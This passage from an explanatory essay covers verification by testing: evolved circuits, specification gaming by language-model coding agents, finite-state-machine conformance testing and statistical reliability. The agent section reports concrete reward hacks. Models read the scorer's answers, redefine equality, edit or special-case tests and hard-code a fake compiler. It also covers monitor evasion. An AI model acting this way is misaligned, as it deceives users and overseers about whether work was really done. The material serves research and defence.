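One remedy is to vary the conditions while the search is still running. Thompson proposed this after the tone experiment and described his attempt in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Whitley and colleagues describe his apparatus, the "Evolvatron", as an artificial environment that exposed candidates to controlled stresses during evolution. Thompson took the final population of the tone experiment and let it evolve further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of conditions such as temperature and supply voltage. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

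Thompson and Layzell then repeated the exercise with a 6 megahertz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a purely digital simulation of the design behaved exactly as the real circuit did. Nobody had required the search to follow the digital rules. It probably did so because a mechanism that relies on the peculiarities of one chip scores badly on the others, while a digital mechanism works on all of them.

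Varying the inputs in the same way has not always worked. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 possible inputs. When they scored candidates on only some of the 64, the search did not find a circuit that was right on all of them, even when they drew a new random selection in every generation.

Another way to vary the tests is to use both a simulator and real hardware. Some circuits that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory group evolved in simulation did not work on a programmable chip, and some that they evolved on the chip did not work in simulation. The group therefore used both, either combining each candidate's two scores or assigning each one at random to the simulator or the chip, so that designs that did badly in either would die out over the generations. This method, which they called mixtrinsic evolution, discourages designs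 that exploit a flaw in the simulator or a quirk of the chip.

A second remedy is to restrict which designs the search can reach. To obtain gates that could drive other gates, Stoica and colleagues allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors. The search then found suitable circuits almost ten times faster. A good restriction raises s, the share of sound designs in the calculation above, before any testing starts, by putting some of the engineers' knowledge back into the process. But a search restricted in this way could never have produced a radio. As Bird and Layzell point out, constraints make circuits easier to understand but give up the possible advantages of unconventional design.

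Engineers can also hold some tests back and apply them only to the finished design. The search did not use these tests to choose among candidates, so a pass is less likely to be an accident of selection. This protection weakens if the engineers repeat the search until a design passes the held-back tests, because those tests then become part of the selection.

Charles Ofria ran into an extreme form of this problem with evolving programs that copied themselves. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test environment, and the surviving programs were ones that stopped copying when they received those inputs. He then gave the test environment the same random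 mix of inputs as the normal one, which helped, but the rates still crept up. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, and a program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors there.

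### The gate that reached silicon

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory group did have an evolved circuit made, using a new design rather than one of the faulty gates. It works as a NAND gate at one supply voltage and as a NOR gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are low, at another. No conventional design existed that did this. During the search, the group tested every change of input that should change the output, allowed inputs only at control terminals, and simulated each candidate for 1.5 seconds so that circuits relying on stored charge would fail. In other tests, kept for the finished design, the circuit drove a copy of itself, tolerated 10 per cent changes in supply voltage, and worked at −20 and at 200°C, although the search had used only one temperature. When the group had the gate made on a prototype chip and applied all the input sequences, its behaviour agreed very well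 with the simulation. Stoica and colleagues called this the first validation in silicon of a custom chip circuit designed by evolution.

This is one gate with six transistors, but it is a counterexample to the suspicion that evolved circuits can never be predictable. It also shows that a good list of test conditions comes from earlier failures. The group knew to test falling outputs, slow signals and copies of the gate because earlier gates had failed in those ways. This method could not identify conditions that had not yet caused a failure. Stoica and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can reliably assume anything about an evolved circuit's performance outside the points tested during evolution, and that the circuit may be sensitive to some feature of the manufacturing process that the engineers lack information about.

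Bird and Layzell give a more general reason why the list of conditions to test cannot be completed. A circuit's surroundings can vary in an unlimited number of ways, and which of them matter depends on the circuit. For a conventional design, engineers can work this out from the mechanism and leave most conditions out of their tests. To do the same for an evolved circuit, they would first have to know its mechanism. Some of Layzell's oscillators, which had reached their target frequency as intended, stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the experimenters reloaded them, these circuits worked whether the iron was on or off, but not if the experimenters set the board's switches in a different order.

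## Language-model agents that satisfy the check and miss the purpose

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with a set of tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Software firms use agents to write and repair code, and often check the work with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. An agent can often open the file that contains its tests, whereas an evolved circuit can exploit only what happens to be connected to it or nearby.

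*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects examples of models passing a test without doing the task. In one task, o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, had to write a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer, then timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. The program searched the scorer's running code for the answer and returned it without doing any calculation. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish. In another run, o3 redefined the equality test so that its output would match anything.

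The repair program GenProg also found ways to pass without doing the job, but unlike o3, it had no information about what its users wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. On a different task, METR tried asking o3 to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, but this hardly helped, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs.

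### How training rewards whatever the grader accepts

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems that a program can grade. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at each problem and the grader scores them. Each attempt then receives an "advantage",

A = (r − m) / d,

where r is its score, m the average score of the group and d the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The computer adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

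Suppose a problem is too hard for the model. Seven of eight attempts fail without tampering with the test and score 0, while the eighth rewrites the test and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed attempt about −0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to rewrite tests. If one of the seven had solved the problem properly, it would have received the same advantage as the exploit, because the formula uses only the scores.

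*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that separates passing the check from doing the task. Four open models train for 500 steps on 1,461 programming-contest problems. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward, along with a bonus for correct formatting, while a strict evaluator scores the same submissions for auditing only. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the reward has diverged from the task.

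Models are usually evaluated after training has ended, when a high score no longer brings a reward. METR therefore regards cheating in an evaluation as evidence of what the model learned in similar environments during training.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it given reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the version with the added training gamed its instructions more often, with a relative increase of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits with much of the training having been on coding.

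Five of the eight settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues involve no code. In one, the model works as a customer service agent and must send every customer a link to rate the conversation. They measure gaming by how much more often the model leaves out the link when the customer is angry than when the customer is friendly. They could not determine whether such behaviour spreads from exploits that earned rewards in training or comes from the general style of reasoning that the training produces.

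Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers refined mainly with worked examples, took illegitimate shortcuts at a rate of 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they refined by reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9 per cent. All the training after the shared base differed, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but the difference is in the same direction as in the four pairs.

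### Tests that no honest answer can pass

A successful exploit and a correct solution both pass the tests, so counting exploits usually means reading the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the written task. Most of its evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects, each with tests that the original human repair passed. If a test required a function to return 4 for some input, the "one-off" version required 5 instead, and the "conflicting" version required both 4 and 5. The agent had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass broke those instructions.

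On the 349 conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. The ideal score was zero. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks, but an agent might have thought the altered test in those tasks was a better statement of what the user wanted. The conflicting version can't be read that way. On one-off versions of short programming-contest problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent.

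The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected answers. Other agents used a counter to make a function return one answer on the first call and another on the second, or wrote code that recognised the test and handled it differently.

These rates are high partly because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Thaman's tasks all have honest solutions, and the rates for 13 models on them ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On METR's software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection and in every run of one task from another, where the model could see the entire scoring program. A single "cheating rate" for a model means little without a description of the tasks and what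 the agent could see.

### Failing the purpose without a trick

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as the specification required. The measure is the gap

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

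In their most striking case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each input and returned the stored result. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The program supervising the run kept the table because it kept whichever version passed the most visible tests.

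Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not find columns that another part had brought in. The largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

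Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an agent that tries and fails to make its features work together will also show a gap. Such failures may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in their study, while in ImpossibleBench the more capable models generally cheated more. A buyer who sees only the visible results, though, has the same problem with the database as with the fake compiler.

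An agent's code can pass a project's tests and still not be good enough to accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests, which it had not seen, in 38 per cent of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission.

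METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with better controls. Four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 submissions by five models, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68 per cent of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34 per cent became a score of 50. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

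Some of those rejections were for style, and others were because the repair did not work or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR concluded only that people overestimate an agent's usefulness if they take its test score literally. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Three scores from one evaluation

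Gaming also makes evaluations of how capable a model is less reliable. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

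| Runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheated run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

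In August 2026, METR found that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4 per cent of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task had not mentioned.

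The engineers had picked problems that o3 often failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of all 500 were faulty. OpenAI had already paid for an expert review in 2024 to remove such faults.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes in its reasoning. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A pass on such a task can therefore show that the answer was in the model's training data.

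Wrongly rejecting good work also makes the remaining passes less trustworthy. Let s again be the share of solutions that are sound and a the share of unsound ones that pass, and let r be the share of sound ones that pass. Then

P(sound | pass) = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × a).

If half the solutions are sound and a tenth of the unsound ones pass, then 91 per cent of passing solutions are sound when r, the share of sound solutions that pass, is 1. That falls to 83 per cent when r is one half. In ImpossibleBench r is zero, so every passing solution is unsound. If developers use such a faulty test as a grader in training, only unsound solutions that pass it receive a positive advantage.

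OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Most types of fault resemble the earlier ones, but in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

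### What the remedies achieve

Closing a known loophole works well. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a large log file for certain records, and o3 found and copied a grader's file that listed them. When Thaman removed access to the grader's file, o3 did the search. Such measures cut exploits by 87.7 per cent across the benchmark without reducing success on the tasks. But people can only close loopholes they know about, and models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions.

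In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues showed agents additional tests that combined several features. The gap for the database task then fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points, and the gaps for several other programs barely changed.

Hiding the tests reduced passes on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero. It also lowered honest performance on the original tasks, since programmers and agents both use tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases. Agents can also find tests or solutions that were meant to be hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and several agents in METR's 2025 study of mergeable code found the human solution on the internet. *Hack-Verifiable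 Terminal Bench* (2026) measures this behaviour by planting a solution or a set of tests where an agent might look and recording whether the agent opens it. Every recorded access is real, but agents may cheat in ways the traps don't cover, so the measured rates are minimums.

The wording of the task matters more for some models than for others. On conflicting versions of the contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when Zhong and colleagues gave it loose instructions, and 1 per cent of the time when they told it to stop at a faulty test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, the strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the agents end the task and call for a human did more, lowering GPT-5's rate to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent, but it had much less effect on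 Claude Opus 4.1.

The maintainers in METR's study caught faults that no test covered. They also rejected almost a third of the repairs that their own projects had adopted, so one reviewer's verdict is noisy. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now produce more code than any developer can read, which is why people came to rely on tests.

Another model can help read the records for signs of cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of successful cheating, and the models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility", although the agent's code did the opposite of what the task required.

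Monitors can also read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Thaman found an explicit justification in the reasoning for 72 per cent of exploits. For the rest, a monitor would have to rely on the actions alone.

In 2025, METR warned against penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it exploiting the scorer, because training would then reward exploits that the monitor misses. Early experiments had already produced that result. METR preferred to use the monitor to find the loophole and then repair the scorer. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far less of this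 behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

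## When a finite set of tests amounts to a proof

Babak Hodjat and his colleagues stopped doubting their suspiciously short multiplexer once they had run it on every possible input. A design that violates its specification cannot pass such a test, so the check would have been conclusive even if nobody had ever worked out how the evolved rules produced the answers. It would also have been conclusive however rare correct designs were among those the search could reach, because no faulty designs could pass and outnumber them.

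### Testing every input

Exhaustive testing is practical for some software in real use. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test program that Ashmore's team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used on a control algorithm already in service. The program ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could, within 24 hours, test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Those inputs total 27 bits, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, combinations. At the reported speed, testing them all would take a little over three and a half hours.

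Each additional bit of input doubles the number of tests. The same computer would need 39 days if the program took a fourth 8-bit number, and 27 years if it took a fifth. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers would need 57 million years of testing.

Most of the running time went on the oracle, the part of a test program that decides whether an output is right. Ashmore's oracle was an executable version of a formal specification. Without it, each core could run about a million cases a second, but nobody would know which outputs were wrong.

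Sometimes a tester can try every input in the part of the range that matters most. Ashmore's example is monitoring software that shuts a system down under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, a tester can try them all and prove that the software never fails to request a shutdown when it should. Proving that it never requests an unnecessary shutdown would need a separate argument.

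A complete run is a proof only if the test hardware behaves like the hardware in use and the program is memoryless, meaning that its output depends only on the present input. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's faulty OR gate was not memoryless. *The input pattern order problem* treats such dependence on the order of inputs as a general hazard of evolved circuits. It finds that the search must present inputs in random order, particularly when it evolves digital circuits on a real chip without design rules.

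Random ordering makes such faults less likely, but it cannot prove that a circuit is memoryless. For the 27-bit program, there are 2^54 ways to follow one input with another, the same as the number of multiplications that Dijkstra considered impossible to check. Ashmore's computer would need about 56,000 years to test them all, and would still miss any effect that lasted for two steps. In practice, engineers know that a circuit has no memory because they have looked at the design and found no feedback loop and nothing that stores charge.

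### Choosing part of the truth table

When a circuit has too many possible input combinations to test them all, a tester would like a smaller set that is just as conclusive. Imamura, Foster and Krings (2000) argued in *The test vector problem and limitations to evolving digital circuits* that there is probably no efficient way to find such a set for an evolved circuit. They based the argument on the problem chip factories face in finding a short list of test vectors, each a single combination of inputs, that will expose any manufacturing defect.

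An AND gate's output should be high only when both inputs are high. Factories commonly assume that a defect leaves one wire stuck high or stuck low. Under that assumption, three tests are enough: both inputs high, only the first high, and only the second high. Any stuck wire gives a wrong output on at least one of them, so the factory can skip the fourth combination, with both inputs low.

An evolutionary search that used the same three vectors could produce a gate whose output is high whenever its two inputs are equal. That gate passes all three tests but gives the wrong output when both inputs are low, the fourth combination. The factory could leave that combination out because its gates were built to a known AND design and fail in known ways. The search starts from no such design, so nothing rules out the faulty gate.

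If a tester leaves m lines of a one-output circuit's truth table untried, 2^m different functions agree with every test. Ten missing lines leave 1,024 candidates, only one of which meets the specification. Even in a factory, where engineers have the full circuit diagram, nobody knows a method that quickly finds the test vectors for every circuit. Miller and Thomson's failure to evolve a correct multiplier from some of its 64 input combinations fits this argument, though a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof.

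### Combination locks

For a system with memory, the tester has to try sequences of inputs. The usual model is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input together determine the output and the next state.

In 1956 Edward Moore published thought experiments on such machines, asking what an experimenter could learn about a machine's insides by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. One of his examples was the combination lock. A lock with ten digits and a six-digit code has seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to six, and any wrong digit sends it back to the start. A tester who knows all this but not the code may have to try a million sequences, because a failed code rules out only itself.

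Suppose a box is specified to stay shut whatever anyone types. If the only alternative is that it opens to a single six-digit code, a tester who tries all million codes without opening it has verified the box. After 999,999 codes she has not, because the last one might still open it. If the code could have seven digits, her million tests are very little evidence that the box meets its specification.

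Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* why a finite set of tests can be conclusive only for a restricted class of machines, which testers call the fault domain. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine that behaves exactly as specified for N inputs and differently afterwards will pass every test. Testers usually restrict the class by setting an upper limit on the number of states.

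### Three tests for a turnstile

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently worked out how to test a machine whose number of states has a known limit. Their procedure, the W-method, needs a specification written as a finite-state machine. If an implementation passes the tests and has no more states than the specification, it must give the same outputs as the specification on all of the infinitely many input sequences, according to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026).

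The set of tests is

T = C · I^(≤k+1) · W,

where the dots mean "followed by". C is a set of sequences that lead to every state in the specification. I^(≤k+1) is every possible sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and k is the number of extra states that the implementation might have. W is a set of sequences whose outputs distinguish any two states of the specification. So the tester goes to each state, tries everything for a few steps, and then checks where the machine has ended up.

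Vaandrager and Melse use a turnstile as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. A coin unlocks it and produces no visible response. A push on a locked bar meets resistance. A push on an unlocked bar lets one person through and locks the turnstile again.

C contains the empty sequence, which leaves the turnstile locked, and a single coin, which unlocks it. W needs only one sequence, a push, because the two states respond to it differently. If the implementation has at most two states, k is zero. Once the tester removes sequences that only repeat the beginning of a longer one, three tests remain, each starting from a reset:

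- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Suppose the responses are all correct. A push straight after the reset met resistance, and a push after a coin did not, so the machine was in a different state each time. It has no more than two states, so the tester has found both. The last push in each test shows which state the previous input led to. After a push on the locked bar, the turnstile was still locked. After a second coin it was still unlocked, and after someone had gone through it was locked again. With eight inputs, and without opening the turnstile, the tester has observed every response and every change of state. This verifies the turnstile, because she can now predict its response to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

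Besides the two-state limit, she has assumed that the turnstile is deterministic, that it has a specified transition for every input in every state, and that she can reliably reset it. Soucha's thesis, *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (2019), limits its methods to machines that meet these three conditions. If the reset sometimes left the turnstile unlocked, the three tests might not all start in the same state, and her argument would fail.

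### What extra states cost

For the turnstile, the formula gives 3 × 2^k tests, so each extra state doubles the number. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests for a specification with n states and d inputs grows in proportion to n² × d^(k+1), and the exponential growth is unavoidable. With ten inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by ten.

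Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester typically has no sensible way to set an upper limit on the number of states in a black box, because every additional yes-or-no variable inside it can double that number. If the turnstile's maker used a controller with a few spare bits of memory, for example, each of those bits could double the number of states the tester has to allow for.

| Spare bits | Possible states | Tests from the formula |
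|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 49,152 |
| 4 | 32 | 3,221,225,472 |

A tester who sets the limit too low can miss a simple fault. Vaandrager and Melse take five tests, generated by a newer method that needs fewer tests, that are conclusive for turnstiles with up to three states, and construct a faulty five-state turnstile that passes them all. It goes wrong on coin, push, coin, push, which occurs when one paying customer follows another. One of the five tests contains those four inputs, but it begins with a push against the locked bar, and after that push the faulty machine responds correctly. With one extra state allowed, the W-method produces six tests, including coin, push, coin, push, which the faulty turnstile would fail.

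Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and some related methods cover far more machines than their inventors claimed. Instead of limiting the number of states, the tester can assume that every state of the implementation is reachable within k inputs from a state that the sequences in C reach. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 then covers machines with up to 9,309 states. The assumption suits accidental bugs, which may well lie a step or two from normal operation, but not a combination lock, whose open state lies at the end of one particular long path. Vaandrager and Melse leave it to future research to establish how often faulty real systems satisfy the assumption. They cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on a train speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which such test sets found more faults than random testing did, even among faults outside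 the assumed class.

A tester who knows more also needs fewer tests. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) uses plausible assumptions about the implementation to restrict the class of machines further, so far fewer tests are needed.

### Where the assumptions fail

Thompson's tone circuit satisfies hardly any of these conditions. Its voltages vary continuously, so it has no finite set of states. Even if each of its 32 working cells held a single bit, it would have 2^32 states, over four billion, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of states. Its input is a voltage that can change at any instant, so it has no finite set of inputs either. It is also doubtful that evolved circuits of this kind can be reset reliably, since some of Layzell's oscillators depended on the order in which the experimenters set the switches.

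A language model is a digital program. If its weights are fixed, its text is limited in length and it makes no random choices, it is a memoryless function of the text it receives. That makes it simpler than the tone circuit in one respect, and a tester could in principle try every text. But models read text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. An agent also has memory outside the model, in the files it writes and the web pages it changes, and nobody has a trustworthy limit on the number of states that memory can be in.

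Most models choose their words partly at random, so one run on one input shows only one of many possible outputs. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to machines that can take several paths on the same input and to machines whose paths have numerical weights. In that theory, a test result is the machine's complete response to a sequence, for instance its total weight. Someone testing a chatbot sees one answer at a time and can only estimate how probable each answer is, so the tests provide statistical evidence instead of a proof.

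Such a proof also requires an oracle, a way to tell whether each response is right. A turnstile's specification provides one for every sequence of inputs, but no written rule separates all good answers to a medical question from all bad ones. A human judge who spent one minute on each answer would need 255 years to get through Ashmore's 134 million cases. Ashmore notes that where nobody can turn all the requirements into an oracle, a program can still check some conditions that every output must satisfy. For a model that writes software, one such condition is that the code runs, but meeting it proves much less than users want to know.

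Each of these proofs depends on a fact about the inside of the system that the tests did not supply, such as that the circuit has no memory, that only one wire can be stuck, or that there are at most two states. Santos-Grueiro reaches a similar conclusion about language models. His impossibility result assumes that the policies a model might follow include one that behaves well only under evaluation, whereas a fault domain excludes such possibilities in advance. He argues that behavioural tests alone cannot in general exclude them, and that verification would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

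What a tester needs to know about a system can be much less than an explanation of how it works. For example, engineers can restrict an evolutionary search to ordinary digital gates with no feedback loops and no stored charge. They can then test all 2^27 inputs in an afternoon, letting the output settle each time. This verifies the circuit they tested on every input, even if they don't know what any of its gates is for.

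## How much reliability a run without failures can show

The buyer of a glass detector cannot prove by testing that it meets its specification, but she can use the 500 recordings it classified correctly to estimate how often it will fail. She can do this without knowing how the detector works, but the estimate is valid only if several assumptions about the recordings and the detector are true.

### The rule of three

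Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the failure probability at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5 per cent of the time, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

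p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives 3/n as an upper limit on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence, after n trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The glass detector's 500 clean trials give a limit of 3/500, or one error in about 167 sounds. On a street with fifty sharp noises a day, a detector at that limit would make about two mistakes a week.

The rule also gives the number of trials a buyer needs. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) lists the same multipliers, 3 and 4.6, for safety equipment.

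| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which a utility company wanted to show that the software that shuts down its nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The company planned to run 5,000 realistic emergencies on a simulator. Running 4,603 without a failure would give 99 per cent confidence that the software met this target.

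The 95 or 99 per cent confidence level describes the test, not the product. If a product's failure probability were above the limit, at most one test in twenty (at 95 per cent) or one in a hundred (at 99 per cent) would finish without a failure. The chance that a particular product is below the limit also depends on how common bad products were before testing.

The confidence figure also assumes a single attempt at the test. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system whose faults nobody ever fixed would eventually pass if it could take the test often enough. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of handling 4,603 demands without a failure. If a hundred such systems take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A search that generates designs until one passes also makes repeated attempts, so the rule of three applies only to trials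 that the search did not use to choose the design.

### Failure rates too small to measure

For failures that could bring down an airliner, engineers commonly work to a target of 10^-9 per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the average wait for one failure during testing. Their example system had a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. With one unit on test, the expected wait is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units tested at once, it is 114 years, although Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units. One failure is also too few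 for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers who repair each fault as they find it can also try to shorten the testing of the final version by plotting how the failure rate falls from one repair to the next and extending the curve to that version. The formulas for doing this are called reliability-growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted line, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour mission requires a rate of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs.

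But the engineers have to find a bug before they can repair it, and the better the program gets, the longer they wait for its next failure. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the line stays straight across eleven powers of ten for which nobody has data.

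The equations are much kinder to systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

D = R × K × t / P,

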